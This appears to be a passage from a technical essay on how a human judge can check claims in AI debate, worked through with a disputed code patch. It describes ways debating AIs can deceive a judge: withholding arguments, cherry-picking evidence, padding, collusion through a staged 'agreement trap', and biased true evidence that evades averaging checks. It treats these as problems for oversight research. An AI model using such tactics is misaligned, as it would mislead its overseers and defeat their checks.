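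True claims are less well protected from the judge's mistakes. If the AI always supplies the right evidence, a true claim survives *n* checks with probability at least *c*ⁿ. Extra checks make it harder for false claims to pass, but they also give the judge more chances to reject a true one.

### Twenty paths through the code

The supporter claims that the code holds the lock on every path. Suppose the code releases it on one of twenty paths. A judge who reads a path at random and never misreads it has a 1/20 chance of finding the fault, so *q* = 0.95. The claim must pass 59 such checks to bring the chance of missing the fault just under 0.05, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. Random checks of twenty objections to the patch require the same number.

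Now suppose the judge misreads 2% of the paths. Then *p* = 1 − 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.951, and the judge needs 60 passed checks. If the code holds the lock everywhere and every misreading makes a check fail, the judge will wrongly reject the claim with probability 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%.

The table compares this with other ways of checking the same claim, all with 2% human error.

| What the judge does | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
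|---|---|---|---|
| Reads paths drawn at random | 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| Reads all twenty paths once | 20 | 2% | 67% |
| Runs a test that exposes any fault half the time | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| Reads the one path that an opponent says is faulty | 1 | 2% | 98% |

The judge could also reread any path that seemed to fail, and reject the claim only if it failed again. If errors in the two readings are independent, this reduces the risk of a false alarm from 2% to 0.04% per check. Random checking would then require 61 checks, and the judge would accept a true claim about 98% of the time. A judge who misread a function once may well misread it the same way again, so it would be safer to have a second reader do the rereading.

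The last row supports looking for a crux. There, the critic claims that the code releases the lock on the retry path, rather than just somewhere in the code. The judge rules correctly on that claim 98% of the time, whether the critic is right or wrong.

The saving comes entirely from the opponent, which has to know where the fault is, want the judge to find it, and stick to the path it named. If the opponent names the faulty path with probability *d* whenever there is one, the judge accepts a false claim with probability 1 − 0.98 × *d*. Keeping this risk below 5% requires a *d* of at least 97%. At 80%, the risk is about 22%. If the opponent guesses, the risk is 95%, no better than with a single random check. An opponent may also know that a fault exists without being able to locate it, as with obfuscated arguments.

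A second opponent could help. If each opponent names the fault in a false claim 80% of the time and their failures are independent, a judge who checks both suggestions accepts a false claim 4.7% of the time and a true one 96% of the time. Copies of one model would probably overlook the same faults, and opponents that collude with the supporter would give no protection.

A judge who doesn't trust the opponent can follow its suggestions in most rounds and check a random requirement in the rest. The guarantee then rests only on the random checks, so it takes many checks to reach. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where the judge carries out 90% of checks correctly and picks a random requirement one time in five. Reaching the 5% target takes 1,663 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes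 them all is practically zero. Even if every check were random, the judge would need 332.

### When small checks beat one large check

A test that exposes any fault half the time is far more efficient than reading one path out of twenty, because it covers the whole claim. Such tests exist for some problems, and the paper uses one that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking matrix multiplication. Suppose an AI claims that the product of two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, is *C*. The judge picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and checks whether *A*(*Bt*) equals *Ct*. If *C* is wrong, at least one entry of *AB* − *C* isn't zero. Changing the entry of *t* that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct*, so at most one of the two values can make them equal. Each check therefore exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

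The paper compares five such checks with multiplying the tables directly, using 20-by-20 tables and the same total effort for both methods. The targets are at most a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10% risk of rejecting a correct one.

| | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
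| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Full multiplication would expose any error if the judge did it perfectly, but the example assumes that a person gets such a long task right only 93.8% of the time. A mistake in one of the five small checks matters less, because the other four can still expose the error. Four small checks would be too few to meet the first target, and six would be too many to meet the second.

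Small checks are better than one large check only if each is easy enough to make up for the extra chances of error. The result in this example depends on the assumed difficulty figures. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets both targets. No one has measured these error rates with people. The rates also have to hold when an AI tries to make each check confusing, so a judge's average success rate on ordinary tasks isn't enough to set *c*.

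The paper does include simulations in which one model questions another, although without the evidence score. They suggest that a judge's usefulness can depend heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a revision, but only 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance was no longer a sign that an answer was correct, probably because it couldn't check what it was asking about.

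### Cruxes that a machine can check

If the AIs can state a crux formally, it can go to a proof checker such as Lean. This nearly removes both sources of error, because a false statement has essentially no chance of passing and the person no longer carries out the check.

The judge still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim the AIs were arguing about. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* warns that checking a formal object doesn't show that it faithfully represents the original claim. The supporter might prove that the code never releases the lock before a write finishes, but define "write" to exclude retries. The proof would be valid, but the patch would still lose data. The critic should therefore have a chance to object to the formal statement before the checker runs. If it objects, the judge has a new crux, which may be only a one-line definition.

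## Detecting manipulation and disputes that no check can settle

A judge can check a crux correctly and still reach a bad verdict, because an AI may have manipulated the exchange that produced the crux. An AI can do this without saying anything false, by leaving out an argument, picking convenient examples, or choosing true evidence for its misleading implications. Other disputes have no crux that anyone can check, even when the AIs are honest.

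### Withheld arguments

In the four-argument version of the patch dispute, suppose the supporter wrote the patch and knows that the code releases the lock on the retry path (d). The critic knows only that overlapping writes can lose data (b). If the supporter discloses (d), the grounded labelling leaves the patch undecided. If it withholds (d), no argument attacks its claim that the code holds the lock throughout (c), and the program accepts the patch.

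Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, study this problem using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which self-interested parties do best by being truthful. In their model, all the agents reveal arguments at the same time and a program computes the grounded labelling. They assume that an outside verifier would catch anyone who invented an argument, but they call hiding one "almost impossible to detect in practice".

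Their first model assumes that each agent wants as many of its arguments accepted as possible. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé instead give each agent one focal argument that it wants accepted, which is closer to a dispute about a patch. They prove that an agent can't gain by withholding arguments if none of its own arguments attacks its focal argument, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a path with an odd number of arrows. The supporter violates this condition because there is a three-arrow path in which (d) attacks (c), (c) attacks (b), and (b) attacks (a), the claim that the patch is safe.

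The proof adds the agent's arguments one at a time. A new argument can remove the focal argument from the grounded labelling only if an odd path connects the two. Without such paths, each disclosure either helps or makes no difference, so the agent may as well disclose everything.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the supporter could also show that the database repairs lost writes. That would defeat (b) whatever happened to the lock, and the supporter would gain nothing by hiding (d).

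If agents can also lie, the theorem needs a second condition, that no argument outside an agent's own set defends its focal argument, directly or indirectly. This condition will rarely hold. For example, a supporter who has no evidence about the lock can still help its case by asserting (c). The judge therefore has to deter lying by checking claims.

A program can search the graph for odd-length paths to find where an AI would have a motive to withhold something. It can't find an argument that nobody has made, but the judge can ask about the gaps. Here the judge would ask the supporter whether the code releases the lock anywhere. A false "no" is a recorded claim that the judge can check, and a refusal to answer is suspicious. The critic should have the same access to the code as the supporter, so that it can raise the fact if the supporter doesn't. Both remedies fail if nobody thinks to look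 at the retry path.

### Picked examples

Sometimes each AI has more evidence than the judge can read and shows only the favourable part. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether past minimum wage increases coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two biased economists know every case. The politician has time to verify four examples from each, but each can easily find four that support their side, so the examples alone don't show who is right.

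The politician can still learn which economist had more supporting examples to choose from. One way is to announce beforehand that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, so the economist with more supporting examples is more likely to have some that fit.

In the general version, the politician announces a random ranking of everything the economists could submit and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked item. In the paper's example, one side has 32 supporting cases and the other has eight. If each submitted a single case, the side with eight would hold the top-ranked one 8/40 = 20% of the time. If the politician instead ranks sets of four cases, the side with 32 has 35,960 possible sets and the side with eight has only 70, so the side with eight wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

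This rule works even if neither side knows the other's options. Heckett and Conitzer prove that in this setting the achievable error generally shrinks only in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. If each side can see the other's options, a different rule makes the error shrink faster than any polynomial in that ratio. Finding a perfect rule is much harder, since deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

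The main limit for a judge of AIs is that the method measures how many examples each side has. That suits a question about which way most of the evidence points, but it would be dangerous for the patch, because one failing test run is enough to reject it and the supporter may have thousands of passing runs. The judge must also verify each submitted example and keep to the announced rule.

### Computational hardness as a protection

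An AI that withholds arguments has to work out which ones to withhold. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) uses an example from earlier work in which a murder suspect says that someone stole the ID card found near the scene. Asked where he was, he says he was at facility A. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his explanation. The paper also gives one case where a player wins only by saying little and another where the same player wins only by saying everything. It proves that choosing a successful move is NP-complete, even in a logic where a program can quickly work out what follows from the statements already made.

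*Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) proves the same result for Dung's frameworks. Two players take turns adding private arguments to a shared graph, and a player who can't leave the graph in a state they want on their turn loses. Under the grounded semantics, choosing a move is NP-complete. If one player has secretly learned the other's arguments, deciding whether it has a strategy that always wins is PSPACE-complete. If the two players collude, finding a sequence of legal moves that ends in the agreed result is Σ₂-complete. In the worst case, cheating therefore takes more computation than honest play, and Maher proposes this difficulty as a barrier to corruption.

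Computational hardness is a weak barrier to manipulation by capable AIs. The idea of relying on it comes from research on voting, where *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) justifies it partly on the grounds that the would-be manipulators are software agents that lack human intuition and can't solve NP-hard problems. That assumption looks poor for a system chosen because it can outthink its judge. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, adds that NP-hardness only bounds the worst case, and that manipulating a vote may often be easy in practice. For elections with three candidates, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that under any reasonable voting rule, even a random manipulation by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability.

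These results about voting don't carry over directly to argument graphs, but manipulation can be feasible there too, despite the NP-completeness. A supporter with twenty private arguments has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible selections, and a program can compute the grounded labelling for each. Honest players face the same NP-complete choice, and an AI that is much better at this search will tend to win for that reason. Searching for the most advantageous selection leaves no obvious trace, so the best protection is an opponent of similar ability with an incentive to expose it.

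### Needless arguments

Padding, where an AI adds arguments that do nothing for its case, is easier to see. An AI can pad to use up the judge's time or to lose on purpose. Two colluding AIs can stage an agreement trap in this way. Suppose the critic and the supporter are colluding. The critic raises the data-loss objection and adds, apparently to be fair, that the retry path never runs. The supporter replies that the code holds the lock. The critic's best answer would be that the code releases the lock on the retry path, but its own remark has already defeated that answer. The judge accepts the patch after what looks like a real dispute.

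Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, proposes preventing such moves by requiring every move to be minimal. A move is minimal if it achieves the player's immediate aim and no smaller part of it would. He proves that a player never gains by making a larger move, because it can add the extra arguments later, so the rule doesn't disadvantage an honest player. The critic's remark about the retry path would break this rule, since the data-loss objection was enough to put the patch in doubt.

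Two rules that sound stricter don't work, because each can make an honest player lose. The first requires players to use the fewest possible arguments. An honest player may then have to answer two attacks with a single argument that is easy to refute, even when two separate answers would be harder to refute. The second limits each turn to one argument, so a player who needs to answer two objections at once can lose despite having both answers ready.

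Checking that a move is minimal is coNP-complete under the grounded semantics. Removing one argument at a time catches some padding but can miss the rest, because a move may fail when either of two arguments is removed but succeed when both are. The opposing AI can name a smaller set that would have worked, and the judge's program can verify this by recomputing the labels. Colluding AIs won't report each other's padding, so a third AI would have to name the smaller set.

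The rule also has drawbacks for finding cruxes. A critic with three sound objections can raise only one at a time, so the judge can't start with the one that is quickest to check. A silly objection is still allowed if it leaves the patch undecided. Limiting AIs to saying no more than they need also conflicts with a judge's wish for full disclosure. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the rule to the arguments an AI volunteers, but not to its answers to the judge's questions.

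No rule of conduct can catch every case of collusion. Maher describes a game in which the opponent can choose between two proper replies, one that wins and one that loses. An honest player who doesn't know the other side's arguments could pick either. Choosing the losing reply in a single debate therefore doesn't prove collusion, though an AI that did so repeatedly would deserve a closer look.

### True evidence with a second purpose

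Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wins with accurate arguments while pursuing another aim. In their example, the debater uses true evidence to show that a bridge is unsafe, but it chooses evidence that also suggests the cause was neglected maintenance, though nobody asked about the cause. The opponent has no reason to object, since every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct.

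The critic of the patch could do the same. Suppose it proves that the code releases the lock, and illustrates the proof only with functions by one programmer. The judge rightly rejects the patch but may also come to think that this programmer is careless.

The formal model uses the debate protocol in which Alice writes out her whole argument and Bob may challenge any step. At each of *T* steps, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. She makes an honest estimate and shifts it by Δ × *Q*, where *Q* is a hidden fact equal to +1 or −1, so all her reports are slightly too high or all are slightly too low. Bob makes his own estimate and objects if it differs from Alice's report by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is about 150 times *K*, the protocol's measure of how strongly small errors affect the answer.

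Two of the theorems describe what Alice can get away with:

- If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning stays within about one or two percentage points of what it would be without the shift.
- If no step is nearly certain, what the judge sees reveals an amount of information about *Q* that grows at least in proportion to *h* × min(1, Δ²*T*), where *h* is the judge's initial uncertainty about *Q* in bits.

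With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the largest shift covered by the first result is just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that shift, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. This estimate is rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that biases this small matter mainly in very long debates.

Holland and colleagues measure how much the judge could learn about *Q*, not whether the judge forms a false belief. In their model, the leaked information is true. A debater with worse intentions could presumably use the same freedom to suggest something false, but the theorems don't cover that case. Holland and colleagues mention work by Hu and colleagues in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

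This kind of Alice can be detected if her errors consistently lean in one direction. Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge her average error over the last *W* steps, which exposes any constant shift of at least 1/(*d*√*W*). An Alice who shifts by that much wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. A window of 256 steps can detect a shift of 1/(16*d*), but detecting a shift half that size takes four times as many steps and more work per step for the judge. An Alice who alternated the direction of her shift in a prearranged pattern would apparently pass the test, because her errors would average out.

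Ordinary arguments have no such numbers to average. A judge could instead ask the opponent for a different set of true evidence for the same conclusion, and see whether it leaves the same impression. Someone could also question fresh judges about side issues, such as the programmer's competence, before and after they read the exchange. If their opinions shift on an issue nobody argued, the choice of evidence is influencing them in some way besides proving the claim. The simplest precaution is to show the judge little beyond the crux and the line of code that settles it, because this leaves an AI fewer choices to exploit.

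### Differences of value

Honest AIs can also reach a point where more checking won't help. Suppose the judge has read the code, and both AIs agree that the patch closes a security hole and will lose a few log entries a year. The supporter still wants to merge it and the critic still doesn't, even though they no longer disagree about any facts.

Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation frameworks (2003) show when a verdict depends on such a difference. Each argument gets a label for the value it promotes, and an audience is a ranking of those values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. In symbols, *x* defeats *y* for an audience if

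*x* attacks *y*, and the audience does not rank val(*y*) above val(*x*).

Here the argument for merging the patch promotes security, and the objection promotes complete records. The objection defeats that argument if the audience puts records first, but fails if the audience puts security first, in which case the patch is merged.

A program can compute the labels for every ranking. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does. Comparing the verdicts across rankings applies the flip test to values instead of facts. If the verdict is the same under every ranking, the AIs' difference over values isn't a crux. If it changes, the judge can report which ranking leads to which verdict and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for the software. Checking every ranking is easy with five values, which have 120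 rankings, but harder with ten, which have more than 3.6 million.

In the Rashomon Memory test, value labels would have shown that the agents' dispute over the quarterly review was about goals, not facts.

An AI can manipulate the outcome by giving an argument a misleading value label. Suppose the supporter claims that the code releases the lock, and labels that claim "tidiness". An audience that cares little for tidiness will then dismiss the claim, even though it is a fact. Bench-Capon avoids this by treating fact as a value that every reasonable audience ranks first. The judge should settle the factual claims before computing any rankings, and the other AI should be able to contest the labels. It can be hard to say which value an argument promotes, and many arguments promote more than one.

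### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin described a kind of dispute that is harder to resolve in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He argued that people can resolve a difference by argument only if they share a background of beliefs and preferences. When they disagree about the basic commitments on which their other views depend, neither can give a reason that the other recognises as one. His examples include abortion, where two people may agree on all the biology and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Fogelin thought that people in such disputes may still persuade each other, but not by rational argument.

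Critics have found this too pessimistic. Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people can build common ground while they argue and needn't have it at the start. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that suspending judgment can be a rational way to resolve a disagreement. Feldman's answer is more useful for a weak judge because it makes "no verdict" a legitimate result rather than a failure.

In pragma-dialectics, the parties to a deep disagreement can't get past the opening stage. Jan Albert van Laar and Erik Krabbe, in *Splitting a Difference of Opinion* (2018), consider when such parties may turn to negotiation. For example, two AIs might agree to merge the patch with the retry path switched off. Such a compromise can be sensible, but it doesn't show who was right.

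When an AI rejects every premise and every test it is offered, the dispute may be one that no check can settle, or the AI may be stalling because it expects to lose the check. The record can help tell these cases apart. If the critic accepted the judge's reading of the code on the public function, it can't easily claim that reading code is no way to settle the question of the lock. A developer can also fix the permitted tests in advance, as Krabbe's division of labour suggests, so that refusing one counts as breaking the rules. This stops the stalling, but it can't resolve a real disagreement about whether the tests are any good.

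### Vague terms

Many claims that look checkable turn out not to be. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Whether the firm met the deadline can be calculated from two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. An AI system that enforces thousands of such rules has to separate the conditions it can check from those that need judgment, and the obvious way is to ask a model which are which.

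Rhodes tested how well that works. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) sorted 832 conditions from six sources, producing about 22,000 labels. A condition counted as decidable if a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts without interpretation. This is narrower than "checkable" as used here, because a person can sometimes verify a matter of judgment with a tolerable error rate.

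The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a κ between 0.92 and 0.99 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, an American financial regulator. At least one model dissented on 65% of the AI Act's conditions and 52% of FINRA's.

The models' labels also changed when Rhodes reworded a condition without altering its meaning. Opus reversed its label 33% of the time on borderline conditions and 5% of the time on controls. For GPT-4o, the rates were 44% and 7%.

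No model was consistently the most cautious. The table shows how often each model classified a condition as decidable when, according to the reference label, it needed judgment. The agent rules come from a system that handles credit applications.

| Model | Regulatory text | Agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 46% |

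These errors are the dangerous ones, because a program settles a question that needed judgment and nobody looks at it again. For example, one agent rule forbids setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. Because the agent fills in that field itself, a lookup that seems to check the rule would only show what the agent recorded.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, and only 24 of the agent rules' conditions needed judgment. Two of the models date from 2024, though a newer reasoning model did worse, with 41% on regulatory text and 92% on agent rules. The low agreement doesn't depend on the reference labels, and it reappeared on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted (0.34 to 0.48).

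More detailed instructions produced unanimous answers on 71 previously disputed conditions, but those answers were right only 57.7% of the time. Always answering "decidable" would have been right for 74.6% of those conditions. Agreement that arose without the extra instructions was right 88.8% of the time.

Requiring all four models to call a condition decidable worked better on regulatory text, where 97% of the conditions that passed were decidable by the reference labels, but it found only about a fifth of the decidable conditions. On the agent rules, where the models shared a bias, 83% of the conditions that passed were decidable. Rhodes therefore added a second test that doesn't rely on the models' opinions. A model writes the actual check, and a program accepts the check only if it reads fields the agent can't alter, responds when those fields change, and gives the same result when someone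 rewords the record. This test rejected five of the seven conditions that the four models had wrongly passed, but it also let through far fewer conditions. A check can still pass while covering only part of what the rule requires.

In a dispute between two AIs, then, neither the judge nor the other AI should accept a crux as checkable on one AI's word. The AIs should write down the check, including which results would count for each side, before the judge spends time on it. If the crux contains a vague term, they can split it into more specific claims. "The patch removes a function that people rely on" might become "the documentation lists the function" and "at least ten outside programs call it". The judge can check both, but the AIs still have to agree that ten is the right number. If each new split brings back a word like "reasonable" or "significant", further splitting won't remove the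 vagueness.

### Claims about the distant future

Some claims are clear, but nobody can check them before the judge has to decide. For example, the AIs may disagree about whether the patched program will still be secure in ten years. They can look for relevant evidence available today, such as how often similar programs have failed. But they then have to agree on how much that evidence shows, which may be as hard to settle as the original claim.

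A rough calculation can show whether such evidence is worth collecting. Suppose the judge gives the claim even odds and will merge the patch only at 95% confidence. A finding that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the probability to 2/3. Reaching 95% would take a finding nineteen times as likely, or five independent findings of the weaker kind. If the available evidence could not get the judge to 95%, the judge can skip the check, because no result would change the decision. The judge may still be able to choose an action that is easy to undo, such as releasing the patch to a few users first.

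### When to stop

The four rules below combine these signs. They are a proposal that no published experiment appears to have tested. They assume that someone has already ruled out an extraction error in the graph and that the judge has a safe default, which for the patch is not to merge it.

| What the judge finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The claim could change the verdict, the AIs have written down what would settle it, and the judge's error rate is acceptable. | Check it. |
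| The claim could change the verdict but contains a vague term or several conditions, or people who agree on the facts still answer it differently. | Ask for a finer split, and stop when the same vague term keeps coming back. |
| The AIs agree on the relevant facts, and the verdict changes with the ranking of values. | Report which ranking leads to which verdict, and leave the choice to whoever is responsible. |
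| No available result could change the decision, the AIs share no test, an AI refuses to answer a relevant question, or a critic knows the argument fails but can't locate the flaw. | Withhold a verdict, keep the default, and record what is missing. |
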